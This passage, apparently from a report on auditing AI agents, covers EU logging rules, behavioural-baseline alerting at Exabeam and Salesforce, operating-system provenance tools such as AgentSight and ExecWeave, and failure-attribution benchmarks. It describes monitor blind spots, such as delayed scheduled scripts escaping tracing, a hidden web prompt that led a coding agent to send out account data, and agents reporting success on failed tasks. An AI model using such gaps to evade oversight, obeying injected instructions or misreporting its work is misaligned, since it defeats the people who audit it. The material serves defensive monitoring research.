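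Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and that help the provider and the deployer monitor the system. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, while the deployer is the organisation that uses it. Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.

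The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product.

All three articles cover events rather than the reasons for them. Article 12 is most specific about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Their logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database that the system searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. None of these entries explains why the system found a match. Article 86 separately gives people the right to have the deployer explain certain decisions that affect them, but it doesn't require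 the log to contain the explanation.

None of the three articles requires a company to compare its log with a second record, so a company could keep a log for the full six months without discovering that entries were missing. According to Microsoft, Purview keeps Copilot audit records for 180 days by default, which is one to four days short of six calendar months. A company that relied on those records for a high-risk system would therefore lose them too early unless it changed the setting. Topedia reports that Microsoft's more expensive E5 licence allows retention for up to 365 days.

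## Behavioural baselines for agents at Exabeam and Salesforce

If a company's agents run 5,000 sessions a day, nobody can read every transcript, so even with complete records the company has to choose which ones a person should read. Exabeam, which sells a SIEM, and Salesforce, which sells business software, pick out unusual sessions by comparing agents' activity with a baseline of normal behaviour.

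### Building a baseline for one agent

The software first turns each session into features, which are measurements it can compare across sessions. *Exabeam adds ChatGPT and Copilot to its AI user monitoring service* (Gliddon, 2026) lists the features Exabeam tracks for users and their agents: request volumes, token use, tool calls, web sessions and outbound activity. The order of tool calls can also be a feature. If Payroll Helper has always followed a file read with another read or an answer to the user, an email immediately after a file read would be a new sequence.

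The software then works out what is normal over a reference period. For each feature it can store the mean, μ, and the standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely sessions spread around the mean. The score of a new session's value, x, is its distance from the mean in standard deviations:

z = (x − μ) / σ

In this invented example, the reference period for Payroll Helper is the previous 30 days.

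| Feature | Mean | Standard deviation | New session | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files read | 4 | 2 | 14 | 5.0 |
| Tool calls | 9 | 3 | 18 | 3.0 |
| Share of files labelled confidential | 50% | 20 points | 60% | 0.5 |
| Emails to outside addresses | 0 | 0 | 1 | None |

The emails have no score because the formula would divide by zero. The software needs a separate test for things an agent has never done.

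A simple way to combine the other three scores is to square them, add the squares and take the square root, which gives 5.9. If the company had set its threshold at 5, the session would raise an alert. The combined score is somewhat too high because reading a file takes a tool call, so the same oddity counts twice.

The result also depends on the reference period and the peer group, the similar agents or users that the software compares with this one. If the reference period covers only the first two weeks of a month, an ordinary session at the end of the month, when the company pays its staff, can look extreme. If the company's other finance agents read an average of 12 files per session, with a standard deviation of 5, a session with 14 files scores only 0.4 against that peer group.

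The threshold determines how many alerts analysts receive. If a feature followed a bell curve, about one ordinary session in 740 would be more than three standard deviations above the mean. Counts of files and emails often have a long tail of large but harmless sessions, so false alarms can be much more common than that.

### What Exabeam says its product does

In September 2025, Exabeam added records from Google's Agentspace, a platform for workplace agents, and Model Armor, which screens prompts and answers, to its security platform (Exabeam, 2025). Exabeam treats agents as a new kind of insider. According to Channel Post MEA's *Exabeam Extends Insider Threat Detection To AI Agents With Google Cloud*, the company compares malicious, negligent and compromised employees with agents that malfunction, are misaligned or have come under someone else's control. A baseline could give an agent the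 same score in all three cases.

Exabeam's January 2026 release put investigations of AI activity in one timeline and added ways to track how far a company's agent security had progressed. In Help Net Security's *Exabeam helps teams assess their security posture around AI usage*, Exabeam says that agents make unauthorised changes and that companies can't see who authorised an action or why it occurred. A baseline doesn't show either, so an analyst still needs identity records and the transcript.

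Binder (2026), a product marketer at Exabeam, writes in *Exabeam Agent Behavior Analytics* that the software connects an agent's prompt, tool calls, data access and actions into one session. He argues that misuse usually shows up in a pattern of events rather than a single event, which fits the two-agent attack, where each logged event looked routine. He also claims that the timelines show "cause and effect", but they only show the order of events, which is weaker evidence. An email sent after an agent reads a web page may have nothing to do with the page.

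Binder names five detections for guardrails, the checks that flag or block forbidden prompts and answers. One reports any violation and another reports an abnormal number of them. The other three report the first violation by a user, in the user's department and in the user's organisation. All five depend on a guardrail detecting a violation, so hidden instructions that got past the guardrails would not trigger them. Judging by their names, none compares an agent with its own history.

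Exabeam's field chief information security officer, Findlay Whitelaw, recommends that comparison in TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*. Whitelaw points out that an agent may legitimately work at 3 a.m. or contact dozens of services within seconds. A company that scored Payroll Helper against its employees would get alerts about ordinary work, so Whitelaw looks for behaviour that is unusual for the specific agent.

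On 1 April Exabeam (2026) extended the product to ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot. It argued that companies can't establish what normal AI use looks like without records of what employees ask, what data they share, how often and from where. A later release added Anthropic's Claude and doubled the number of AI detections (patterns the product looks for) to 90, including some for unusual sequences of tool calls. The number of detections doesn't measure how accurate they are.

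When an agent acts for a person, a baseline of its behaviour also profiles that person. Payroll Helper's history, for example, shows when Lindqvist works and what she asks about. Microsoft (2025) announced a risk score for agents in Purview's insider-risk tool, and later planned to release the score in April 2026. The tool replaces users' names with pseudonyms by default, so investigators can look at a pattern before they learn whose it is.

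### Salesforce's three baselines

Salesforce runs Agentforce, a platform on which its customers build their own agents. Two of its security data scientists, Matt Rittinghouse and Millie Huang, explained how the company monitors those agents at a conference for AI security practitioners in March 2026. In *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* (2026), they reported that their system reduces 1.8 million prompts a day to fewer than 30 alerts without reading customers' prompts. A wiki page with the same title summarises the transcript and gives more detail about the method.

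Salesforce monitors agents using records of what each one did, such as its tool calls and database queries. It doesn't inspect the prompts, because they are customer data. The system scores every session against three baselines, and the combined deviation sets the priority of the alert.

| Baseline | Question it answers about a session | Invented example of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| User | Is this unusual for the person? | Lindqvist has never asked an agent about redundancy plans |
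| Agent | Is this unusual for the agent? | Payroll Helper has never read the redundancy folder |
| Organisation | Is this unusual for the customer? | No agent at the company has ever read it |

If Lindqvist takes over a colleague's work, her score may rise while the agent's stays low, because the agent already did the same work for the colleague. According to the wiki's summary, three simultaneous deviations are much less likely than one to arise by chance. This is true if the deviations have unrelated causes, but a new payroll system could raise all three scores at once.

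Some features measure how much data an agent takes, such as the number of database calls in a session and the share of the available data it reads. Others measure how unusual or sensitive the data is, including how often agents normally read a column and whether the column contains personal information.

The team abandoned a feature that scored each query's complexity. It had expected thieves to write complicated queries, but on Agentforce the agents write the queries, so the score mainly reflected the agent's design. Simple counts of calls and of access to sensitive data worked better. The team also stopped combining several tables for each query and used a single one, which cut the model's retraining time to a third.

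Huang described a related proof of concept at another conference in May. The abstract of *When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Huang, 2026) mentions more than 30 features and k-means clustering, which groups agents with similar features. Clustering lets a company form peer groups from what agents do, without relying on their names or departments. An agent far from the centre of its group may need investigation.

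When the Agentforce system raises an alert, a language model turns the feature values into a plain-English explanation. The team chose a simple distance-based score partly so that this explanation could be accurate, even if a more complex model might have detected more. The explanation covers why the session received a high score, but to find out why the agent read an unusual table, an investigator would still need the text that Salesforce doesn't inspect.

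In March, the system was a pilot and took 12 to 24 hours to detect a suspicious session, long enough for data to be stolen. Salesforce plans to score sessions while they run, and to automatically end a session or revoke its access token if the behaviour is "statistically impossible". An agent with a few weeks of history could meet that criterion just because someone gave it a new task.

### What 30 alerts a day means

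The ratio of prompts to alerts, about 60,000 to 1, doesn't show how accurate the alerts are, although the summary calls it a signal-to-noise ratio. Software that picked 30 sessions at random each day would have the same ratio. Nobody has reported how many of the system's 30 alerts a day were correct or how many harmful sessions it missed. Salesforce was still scoring past alerts for correctness at the time of the talk.

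The team also tunes its features and detection logic towards a target number of alerts, so the low figure partly reflects how much work the team chose to give analysts.

The limit is still strict. Salesforce counted more than 12,000 active agents a day, so an agent that worked every day would trigger an alert about once in 400 days on average. At that rate, analysts could investigate each alert properly. But a strict threshold also leaves more harmful sessions unflagged, and the published figures don't show how many.

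### Why agents are hard to baseline

Because a model samples its output, an agent can do the same job in different ways. Suppose an agent answers a question by reading a three-file summary in 70 percent of sessions and 40 original files in the other 30 percent. The mean is 14.1 files and the standard deviation is about 17. An alert set three standard deviations above the mean would trigger at about 65 files, so it would miss a thief who used the agent to copy 60. If the agent always used the summary, with a standard deviation of about one file, the threshold would be about six.

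A baseline can also suddenly become wrong when a company changes an agent's model, instructions or tools. Suppose another agent reads an average of five files per session, with a standard deviation of one. The company installs a new model that checks its work more thoroughly and reads nine. Every ordinary session now scores about 4, and an agent with 400 sessions a day could produce 400 alerts. Whitelaw likewise warns that agents' baselines may change at any point.

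Salesforce expects noisy results during an agent's first 14 days and advises teams to warn analysts. If a company treated every monthly model update as a new agent and ignored its alerts for 14 days, it would have no useful alerts for almost half the year. A better approach is to run the new version on ordinary tasks before release and build its first baseline from those runs. Session records then need to include the model and instruction versions so that the software compares each session with the right baseline.

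Some agents don't last 14 days, since a company may start a new copy for each task and shut it down minutes later. *Agent Observability*, another page on the wiki that summarised the Salesforce talk, notes that agents often lack the lasting identities that user analytics relies on. The company can pool all copies of the same agent into one baseline, but then a copy that an attacker controls adds to the history that the software compares it with.

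Harm done through permitted actions is even harder to detect. Payroll Helper might use its own permissions to read a redundancy plan for a colleague who isn't allowed to see it. If it often reads files in that folder, the number of files, the time and the sequence of tool calls would all be normal. A baseline can detect a large theft more easily than the disclosure of one document, even when the disclosure does more damage.

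### Are narrow agents easier to monitor than people?

*Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents*, from the same wiki, argues by contrast that baselines for agents should give fewer false alarms than baselines for users alone, because companies usually build an agent for a particular job, which makes its behaviour more constrained and predictable than a person's. The page relies on Salesforce's talk, and the summary of the talk gives no false alarm rates to compare.

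The argument is plausible for an agent such as Payroll Helper. It has a few tools and reads from a few folders, and its activity isn't disrupted by job changes or holidays, as an employee's is. A coding assistant like Claude Code has far more freedom. It might correct a comment in one session and rewrite a database in the next, and both would be normal.

Salesforce's experience is consistent with this. The team rejected fixed signatures because no two customers' agents behave identically, but each agent could still behave very regularly. If so, a baseline drawn from an agent's own history would work well, and a peer group of other customers' agents would be a poor guide. Before relying on a baseline, a company can measure how much an agent's features vary between ordinary sessions.

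### Fifty false alarms for every day's work

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when harmful sessions are rare. For example, a hypothetical company's agents run 5,000 sessions a day, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. Its detector flags 90 percent of harmful sessions and 1 percent of harmless ones.

The company has one harmful session every two days on average. The detector finds one about every 2.2 days, misses one about every 20 days, and raises about 50 false alarms a day.

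The share of alerts that are true follows from Bayes' rule:

share true = d × b / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Here b is the proportion of sessions that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate. With b = 0.0001, d = 0.9 and f = 0.01, only about 0.9 percent of alerts, or one in 112, come from harmful sessions. If each alert takes 20 minutes to check, analysts spend almost 17 hours a day on false alarms. That workload could easily cause alert fatigue.

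Reducing the false alarm rate raises the share of alerts that are true much more than improving the detection rate does, because the false alarm rate applies to nearly all of the 5,000 sessions. Even if the detector caught every harmful session, true alerts would rise only from 0.9 to 1 percent of all alerts.

### What contextual records change

Many false alarms have explanations in other records. Payroll Helper may have read 40 files because it was the last day of the month, or because the company installed a new version that morning. With a calendar of payroll runs and a log of changes to the agent, software could resolve such alerts before an analyst sees them.

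Suppose these records correctly explain 80 percent of the company's false alarms but also make 5 percent of its true alerts look harmless, for instance when someone misuses the agent on payroll day.

| Set-up | False alarms a day | True alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline alone | 50 | 0.45 | 0.9% |
| Detection rate raised to 100% | 50 | 0.50 | 1.0% |
| Contextual records explain 80% of false alarms | 10 | 0.43 | 4.1% |
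| False alarm rate cut to 0.1% | 5 | 0.45 | 8.3% |

With the contextual records, checking false alarms takes a little over three hours a day instead of 17. The company could also use the records to rank alerts instead of removing them, so analysts would still reach the misuse on payroll day if they had time.

Contextual records can also reveal harm that a baseline misses. If Payroll Helper's log records which colleague asked for the redundancy plan, and the file store records who may open it, a fixed rule can check whether that colleague is allowed to see it. The rule works on the agent's first day because it needs no history.

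According to the summary of the talk, Salesforce's early engineering logs recorded what had happened but not which user or agent had caused it. Security staff therefore couldn't distinguish a busy user from a compromised agent, and had to work with the engineers to add both the user's and the agent's identity to each entry.

Salesforce uses a separate agent to triage security alerts. Its engineering blog reports that employees' ordinary scripts and installations often resemble attacks, and without broader context the agent makes weaker decisions than experienced analysts. To provide that context, other software fetches only the records relevant to each alert, because raw logs can be too large to retrieve in time.

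### Measuring how well the detection works

The 90 percent and 1 percent in the calculation are invented, and neither Binder nor the summary of Salesforce's talk gives real figures. The two companies' reports come from their own staff, not from an outside test.

A company can estimate its false alarm rate from ordinary use, because almost every session is harmless. The detection rate is harder to estimate, since nobody knows about the harmful sessions that raised no alert. The company has to stage attacks and count how many the detector finds. If it finds 90 out of 100, the true rate for attacks of that kind is probably between about 84 and 96 percent.

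Salesforce plans an exercise of this sort before it lets the system end customers' sessions automatically. One team will generate attacks in a controlled environment, and the data scientists will tune the model by trying to catch them. They will need to hold some attacks back for testing, because a model tuned on one set of attacks will score well on that set whether or not it can detect others.

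## Linking an agent's messages to operating-system records

When a detector flags a session, the analyst usually starts with the agent's own log, which mostly contains requests. Programs go through the operating system to start other programs, open files and make connections, so the operating system's log can fill in what Claude Code's events left out of Marek's session, such as the files that refresh-test-data opened. That log would contain process numbers, file paths and network addresses, but nothing about a failing payroll test.

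An investigator needs both the agent's log and the operating system's records. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes a file. The operating system's record can look the same whether the user asked for the deletion or a poisoned document led the agent to do it. The agent's log could help distinguish these cases, but a logged request to delete a file doesn't prove that the file is gone.

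### Commands that change on the way

The command that runs sometimes differs from the one the agent asked for. A command passes through several pieces of software before it reaches the program that carries it out, and any of them may strip quotation marks or cut off a line. For example, `console.log("test")`, which prints the word "test", can arrive as `console.log(test)`, which refers to a variable named `test`.

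Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, measured how often this happens. They used 47,828 shell commands that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had run on Windows for six developers at one company. Rerunning the commands would have been unsafe, so the researchers sent each one along its original route to a program that only reported what it received.

Of these commands, 1,199 changed on the way, about 2.5 percent of the total and 10 percent of the 11,982 that contained the kinds of text most at risk, such as code or pairs of backslashes. For Claude Code's Bash tool, 12 percent of at-risk commands changed. When the software merged pairs of backslashes, the wrong command ran without any reported error 81 percent of the time. The transcript shows the command as the model wrote it, so an investigator would have no reason to suspect a change.

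These rates may not apply elsewhere. In sessions from two outside developers, only 7 of 657 at-risk commands changed. On Linux, the researchers found no changes in 4,012 Claude Code and Codex commands from nine developers. They have also put their repair tool into a commercial product, which gives them a commercial interest in the problem.

In a staged test, 13 models each had to save a program change with a particular message three times. Every model wrote a correct command, but the Windows route altered it, and only one of the 39 runs saved the intended message. In 19 runs, the agent reported success although the task had failed.

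Information can also be lost before it reaches the model. *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems* (2026) examined 51 effects of flaws in open-source software that agent systems use. Four never appeared in the tool's result, and another 15 appeared there but didn't reach the model's context. A complete record of that context would therefore have missed 19 of the 51.

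### From "Try again" to a changed file

A provenance graph, a network that shows which inputs, processes and files led to which results, can combine the two kinds of record. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on tracing agents. It divides the points in such a graph into evidence units, which have content that someone can compare, and execution units, which are events. In Marek's case, his request, the text of the command and the changed file are evidence units, while the model call and the running programs are execution units.

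Suppose Marek's laptop runs Linux, and his company records both Claude Code's messages and the operating system's events. The agent starts a shell (a program that runs commands) as process 4120. The shell starts a child process, 4121, which copies data into a file named salaries.csv.

| From | To | Evidence for the link | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request: "Try again" | Model call, 10:40:02 | The text sent to the model contains the request | Observed |
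| Model call | Command: refresh-test-data | The model's reply contains the command | Observed |
| Command | Shell, process 4120 | The shell started 30 milliseconds after the reply, with the same command | Inferred from timing and content |
| Shell, process 4120 | Child process 4121 | The operating system recorded 4120 starting 4121 | Observed |
| Child process 4121 | salaries.csv | The operating system recorded 4121 writing to the file | Observed |
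| Payroll database | salaries.csv | Process 4121 connected to the database before it wrote the file | Inferred from timing |

The third link, between the agent's records and the operating system's, is an inference. Without it, the investigator can't tell what the request did or why the file changed. The last link is also uncertain, because process 4121 could have connected to the database and then written made-up salaries. Someone would have to open the file or check the database's log to find out.

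Wang and colleagues call a link "instrumented" if the running software emitted it, "inferred" if a person or a model assigned it afterwards, and "declared" if the agent reported it itself. They don't count order in time as a link.

### AgentSight

AgentSight (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source tool that monitors an agent from outside its code. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system. Each program runs when a chosen event occurs, such as the start of a process. The kernel loads a program only if it can confirm that the program will finish and use memory safely.

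AgentSight records activity at two boundaries, one between the agent and the model and the other between the agent and the kernel. The agent encrypts its messages to the model provider, so AgentSight attaches probes to the functions in the agent's encryption library that send and receive data. These probes capture each message just before encryption and each reply just after decryption. At the kernel boundary, AgentSight records processes starting, files opening and network connections. A filter keeps only events from the agent and its descendant processes.

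This method doesn't require changes to the agent. According to eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 1.0.29*, a page from the tool's developers, it works even with closed-source agents. The page for an earlier release, eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 0.2.25*, lists the records the tool collects, including commands, exit status, changed files, network destinations, prompts and responses. For Marek's session, these records would cover much of what Claude Code's standard events leave out.

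AgentSight then matches the two sets of records using three signals:

| Signal | What AgentSight compares | Marek's session |
|---|---|---|
| Process lineage | Which process started which | Claude Code started the shell, and the shell started 4121 |
| Timing | Whether an action came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model reply | The shell started 30 milliseconds after the reply |
| Content | Whether file names, web addresses or commands in the reply also appear in the system event | Both contain refresh-test-data |

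Zheng and colleagues overstate their case when they write that the signals together establish causes "definitively". If Marek had needed 20 seconds to approve the command, for example, the timing signal would have failed. Lineage and content would probably still have identified the shell, unless the agent had started several shells with the same command.

In a second stage, AgentSight sends the matched records to another language model, instructed to act as a security analyst. This model writes an assessment and gives a confidence score. It can recognise attacks that no one has written a rule for, but its assessment, like the agent's own explanations, is generated text and can be wrong.

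The researchers tested AgentSight on three cases. In the first, a coding agent had to download and build a program whose instructions pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt and sent a file listing the machine's user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, which ran from the first visit to the page to the final transfer. A second model reported an attack with high confidence because the agent's actions didn't fit its stated goal.

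In another case, a research agent kept calling a search tool with the same incorrect arguments, and the second model identified the repeated error. In the third case, six coding agents were working on one project, and AgentSight's records showed that some were waiting for others to release files. The agents' separate logs might not have revealed this. These cases show that the method can work, but the paper gives no false alarm rate or detection rate.

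The researchers also measured how much AgentSight slowed Claude Code. It added 3.4 percent to the time for studying a project, 4.9 percent for writing code and 0.4 percent for compiling, an average of 2.9 percent over three runs of each task. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), who built a competing tool, measured 4.5, 2.5 and 1.7 percent on similar tasks, also an average of 2.9 percent. The differences between individual tasks may mean little, because an agent can take a different number of turns on each run.

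### ExecWeave

AgentSight uses several clues to link events that seem to belong together. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) takes a more cautious approach, because a wrong link can cause one agent to be blamed for another's action. The tool stores the agent's reports separately from the operating system's observations, and it labels every link in its graph to show where the link came from.

To match a command with a process, ExecWeave searches for processes that started after the agent issued the command. The search covers three seconds at most, and ends sooner if the tool call finishes or the agent issues another command. A process is a candidate if its program name or its arguments match the command. The rule for drawing a link is:

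φ(s) = r if K(s) = {r}; otherwise no link

ExecWeave links a command s to a process r only when r is the sole member of K(s), the set of candidate processes. It labels the link as inferred and non-causal. If there are several candidates, it doesn't choose the closest match.

ExecWeave also grades the evidence behind each finding. Links from traced system calls (a program's requests to the kernel) can get an A, and links from periodic snapshots of running processes can get a B. Weaker observations that don't show a cause get a C, inferred links get a D, and links with too little information get a U. A finding gets the lowest grade of its supporting links. In Marek's case, "process 4121 changed salaries.csv" could get an A, but "the agent's command changed salaries.csv" would get a D because it depends on the inferred link.

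Wong and Chen tested the whole system on one real run, using the agent framework AutoGen and a small language model on the same machine. The run had four model calls, and ExecWeave produced a graph with 60 points and 61 links. It connected three agents to the operating system's records, but all three ran in the same process, so a record of what that process did would not by itself show which agent was responsible.

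ExecWeave tested its command-matching rule only on event streams that its researchers had written themselves. When two processes fitted a command, the rule correctly linked it to neither. When the researchers removed the true process and left one similar process, the rule could wrongly link the command to the one that remained. A simpler rule that compared only the program's path did equally well on these tests, so there is no evidence yet that the more elaborate matching helps.

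ExecWeave's standard collector can miss processes in practice because it only takes periodic snapshots. If a process starts at a random moment and runs for less time than the interval between snapshots, the chance of seeing it should be about its running time divided by the interval. Wong and Chen measured the actual share seen in sets of 30 runs.

| Typical running time | Interval between snapshots | Expected share seen | Actual share seen |
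|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 82% | 60% |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 3% | 0% |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 61% | 70% |
| 263 ms | 500 ms | 53% | 43% |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 100% | 100% |

Many commands finish in a few milliseconds, so ExecWeave can miss them between snapshots. If a similar process starts around the same time as a missed command, ExecWeave may find that process as the only candidate and draw a false link. On Linux, ExecWeave can trace system calls instead of taking snapshots, but the researchers didn't evaluate that option in the same way.

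The standard collector is also slow. It added a median of 409 percent (about 0.4 seconds) to the running time of a very short task, 85 percent (about 1.1 seconds) to a medium one and 62 percent (about 2.6 seconds) to a longer one. These tasks constantly performed file operations and started new processes, without waiting for a model, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with AgentSight's. The overhead is still too high to call ExecWeave lightweight, and Wong and Chen don't describe it that way.

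### AgentTrace

A company that develops its own agents can record their activity from inside the software. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a Python package of the same name that does this, producing three kinds of record. Operational records show when each of the agent's functions started and finished. Cognitive records contain prompts, replies and any reasoning text the model supplies. Contextual records cover the agent's use of databases, web services and other outside systems.

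AgentTrace collects operational records by putting a wrapper around each function. When the agent calls the function, the wrapper records the start, runs the original code, and records the result or the error. AgentTrace collects contextual records using OpenTelemetry's software, which modifies common Python libraries so that they record their own activity.

This makes some links much easier to establish. If one of Payroll Helper's functions queries a database, the records of the function and the query can carry the same trace identifier, so an investigator doesn't have to match them by time. AgentSight could observe the network connection, but would have to infer which part of the agent's work it belonged to.

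AgentTrace covers only the software it modifies. If the agent starts a shell, AgentTrace can record the request to start it, but not the files that the shell's child processes change. Like other telemetry from an agent's own software, its records are also exposed to any intruder who takes control of that software.

AlSayyad and colleagues describe AgentTrace's overhead as low, but they report no measurements of it and no tests of whether the records help investigators. AgentTrace's cognitive records are useful evidence of what the model wrote. Wang and colleagues would classify a link based on that text as "declared", because a model can cite a document it didn't use or act on one it never mentioned.

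### Following a file after the agent has stopped

AgentSight follows the agent and its descendant processes, but the effects of a run can continue in programs that the agent never started. Bao and colleagues give the example of an attacker who gets an agent to write a script and schedule it to run an hour later. The operating system's scheduler starts the script, so the script is not a descendant of the agent, and the one-hour delay far exceeds AgentSight's 500-millisecond limit.

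AgentLoupe instead labels files and processes. When the agent sends a new prompt to the model, AgentLoupe labels that exchange. Any process the agent starts inherits the label, as does any file that process writes and any program that later opens the file. In a staged version of the attack, AgentLoupe traced the delayed network connection back to the original request.

Labels can spread too widely. If an agent edits a shared settings file, every program that reads the file could inherit the label, even if the edit didn't affect it. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label for each new prompt and recording its connection to the old one. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often their labels produce false links or miss real ones. Their evidence is two staged cases. They argue from AgentSight's design that AgentSight would fail on both, but they don't report a side-by-side test. AgentLoupe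 slowed the three tasks by 4.5 to 8 percent.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared a similar approach with an ordinary application trace. An agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it, then an unrelated monitoring script read the file and wrote to its own log. The application trace, from a tool called Langfuse, contained nothing about the monitoring script because nobody had set that script up to send records to Langfuse. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, across two types of computer and two versions of the tool. The researchers designed the workload to produce this chain, so the test shows that the rules work as intended, but not how many false links they would create on a busy machine.

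Agent-Warden records some false links by design. When a child process ends, the tool marks the parent as influenced by the child, even if the parent used nothing the child produced. Cui and colleagues chose this rule to keep very short processes from dropping out of the graph. The tool added 0.2 to 3.5 percent to running time. It doesn't read the agent's messages to the model, so its graph contains no prompts.

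If someone opened salaries.csv a week after Marek's session, labels like these could connect that access to the agent's command. But Agent-Warden stores its labels in memory and loses them when the computer restarts, so on a laptop that restarts every few days, the label might be gone by then.

### Remote machines and parallel runs

All of these monitoring tools can collect less data when an agent or its tools run on someone else's computer. If Payroll Helper runs on a hosted platform, the company can't load eBPF programs into the provider's kernel. If a local agent calls a remote tool, the company's records can show the request, the address and the reply, but not which files the remote tool opened. Wong and Chen warn that the same is true of hosted models and remote MCP servers. An investigator would need the provider's logs and a shared identifier to connect them with the company's own.

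Parallel runs make matching harder even on a single computer. Suppose two of Marek's agents run the same test command within a few milliseconds. Each command would match both new processes in timing and content. If a single program had started both processes for the agents, lineage wouldn't separate them either. ExecWeave would leave the commands unlinked, which is accurate but doesn't help someone who needs to know which agent caused the damage. Wong and Chen suggest passing an identifier from the tool call to the process it starts. This would replace a guess with a recorded link, but agents, tools and monitoring software would all have to support it.

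This approach can also produce a lot of data. ExecWeave saved about 12 MB during its longer test, which lasted less than seven seconds. At that rate, an hour of activity would fill about 6.5 GB. Most agents would produce much less because they spend a lot of time waiting for a model. But a company can't safely discard all records of routine file access, since one of them may be the link an investigator later needs. The store would also contain decrypted messages, so it would carry the same privacy risks as full logging in Claude Code.

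Kernel records are harder for an agent to alter than its own log if the agent hasn't gained control of the kernel, which Cui and colleagues state as an assumption of their design. Someone could still change the records after collection. ExecWeave saves a list of digital fingerprints that can reveal changes to its files, but Wong and Chen point out that this offers little protection if an attacker can rewrite the list too. Wang and colleagues found no reports of signed or tamper-evident records in the descriptions of the tracing systems they reviewed, including AgentTrace.

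Even a complete graph wouldn't explain why the model chose refresh-test-data. The captured model call might show where the command's name appeared in the model's input, but not whether that text led the model to choose the command.

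## Tests of finding the faulty step in a log

Even with a complete record of what an agent read, wrote and did, someone still has to find where a failed run went wrong. A long log can take a person half an hour to read, so companies have a reason to give the job to another language model. Researchers call this job failure attribution. They test it by giving a model the log of a failed run and asking which agent or step caused the failure.

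### Three mistakes and a wrong total

In this invented example, Lindqvist asks Payroll Helper to email the warehouse's overtime total for March to the accounts department. Her company's payroll month for March runs from 21 February to 20 March. After ten steps, the accounts department has the wrong total, and the log contains three mistakes.

| Step | What the agent did | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
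| 2 | Took "March" to mean 1 to 31 March | The payroll month has different dates |
| 6 | Accepted a total of €18,400 from the timesheet system | A note with the result warned that six timesheets still needed approval |
| 9 | Emailed €18,400 to accounts | The correct total was €21,150 |

Each mistake could be called the cause. The misreading of "March" came first and led to the other two. The agent had a clear warning in the note at step 6, and following it up would have led to the payroll calendar. The email at step 9 did the actual damage, and a quick question to Lindqvist would have prevented it.

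Among such candidates, the decisive step is usually taken to be the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Here that is step 2. Every timesheet up to 20 March was already approved, so with the right dates the agent would have received the correct total and no warning.

A rule that picks a single faulty step makes scoring easy, but that step isn't always the most useful one for the company to fix. The company can't easily stop an agent from ever misunderstanding a date, but it could make the agent's software pause whenever a tool result contains a warning, which would deal with step 6.

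The rule also depends on what counts as a correction. Suppose the agent began by opening the timesheet system. If it had opened the payroll calendar instead, it would have seen the right dates. Changing step 1 would therefore also have saved the run, even though opening the timesheet system wasn't a mistake. Unless a correction has to replace a mistake, the rule will often pick a step at the start of the log.

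Two independent mistakes cause a different problem. If the agent had also left out agency workers at step 4, correcting either that or the dates alone would still have left the total wrong. Under the rule, the faulty step would then be a later one where the agent could still have corrected both mistakes, such as the email.

### Who&When and TRAIL

Much of this research uses Who&When, a collection of failed runs from 2025. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists it as 184 tasks with human-made labels. *DeFA* (2026) describes one run in which one agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another used it to compare two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gave the resulting count. Step 16 is labelled as the faulty step, so choosing step 12 or step 19 would score nothing.

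Researchers usually report two scores. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which the model names the labelled step. Agent accuracy is the share in which it names the right agent, whichever step it picks. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that agent accuracy is the coarser measure. Payroll Helper worked alone, so any answer would name the right agent. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also reports a score that accepts near misses. In a ten-step run with the label at step 6, a tolerance of three steps would accept seven of the ten answers.

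In *TRAIL*, a model has to find and classify every error in a run, not only the decisive step. Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) collected 148 traces in OpenTelemetry format from agents that researched questions on the web or fixed bugs in real software projects. They restricted the bug-fixing agent, for example by limiting its output length, to provoke more errors.

Four people with experience in software engineering and log debugging labelled the traces, spending 30 to 40 minutes on each, and found 841 errors. The team reports high agreement between labellers on a separate set of 63 traces.

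Those 841 errors average almost six per trace. About 42 percent were formatting errors or failures to follow instructions, and many did little harm. A model that lists every error in a log therefore hasn't identified the cause of the failure, because most of those errors may not have affected the result.

The best model in the original test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got both the location and the type of error right only 11 percent of the time. It scored 18 percent on the web research traces and 5 percent on the bug-fixing traces, which averaged more than 600,000 tokens. Three of the eight models couldn't process the bug-fixing traces. Early scores on Who&When were also low, with *AgenTracer* reporting accuracy generally below 10 percent for the reasoning models of its time. All these models are now several generations old.

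### What newer models score on Who&When

Zhao and colleagues tested eleven models on 126 of the Who&When runs. They left out the other 58, which had a different format and length. Each model was given the whole run at once, with every step cut to 1,500 characters, and picked one step as the faulty one.

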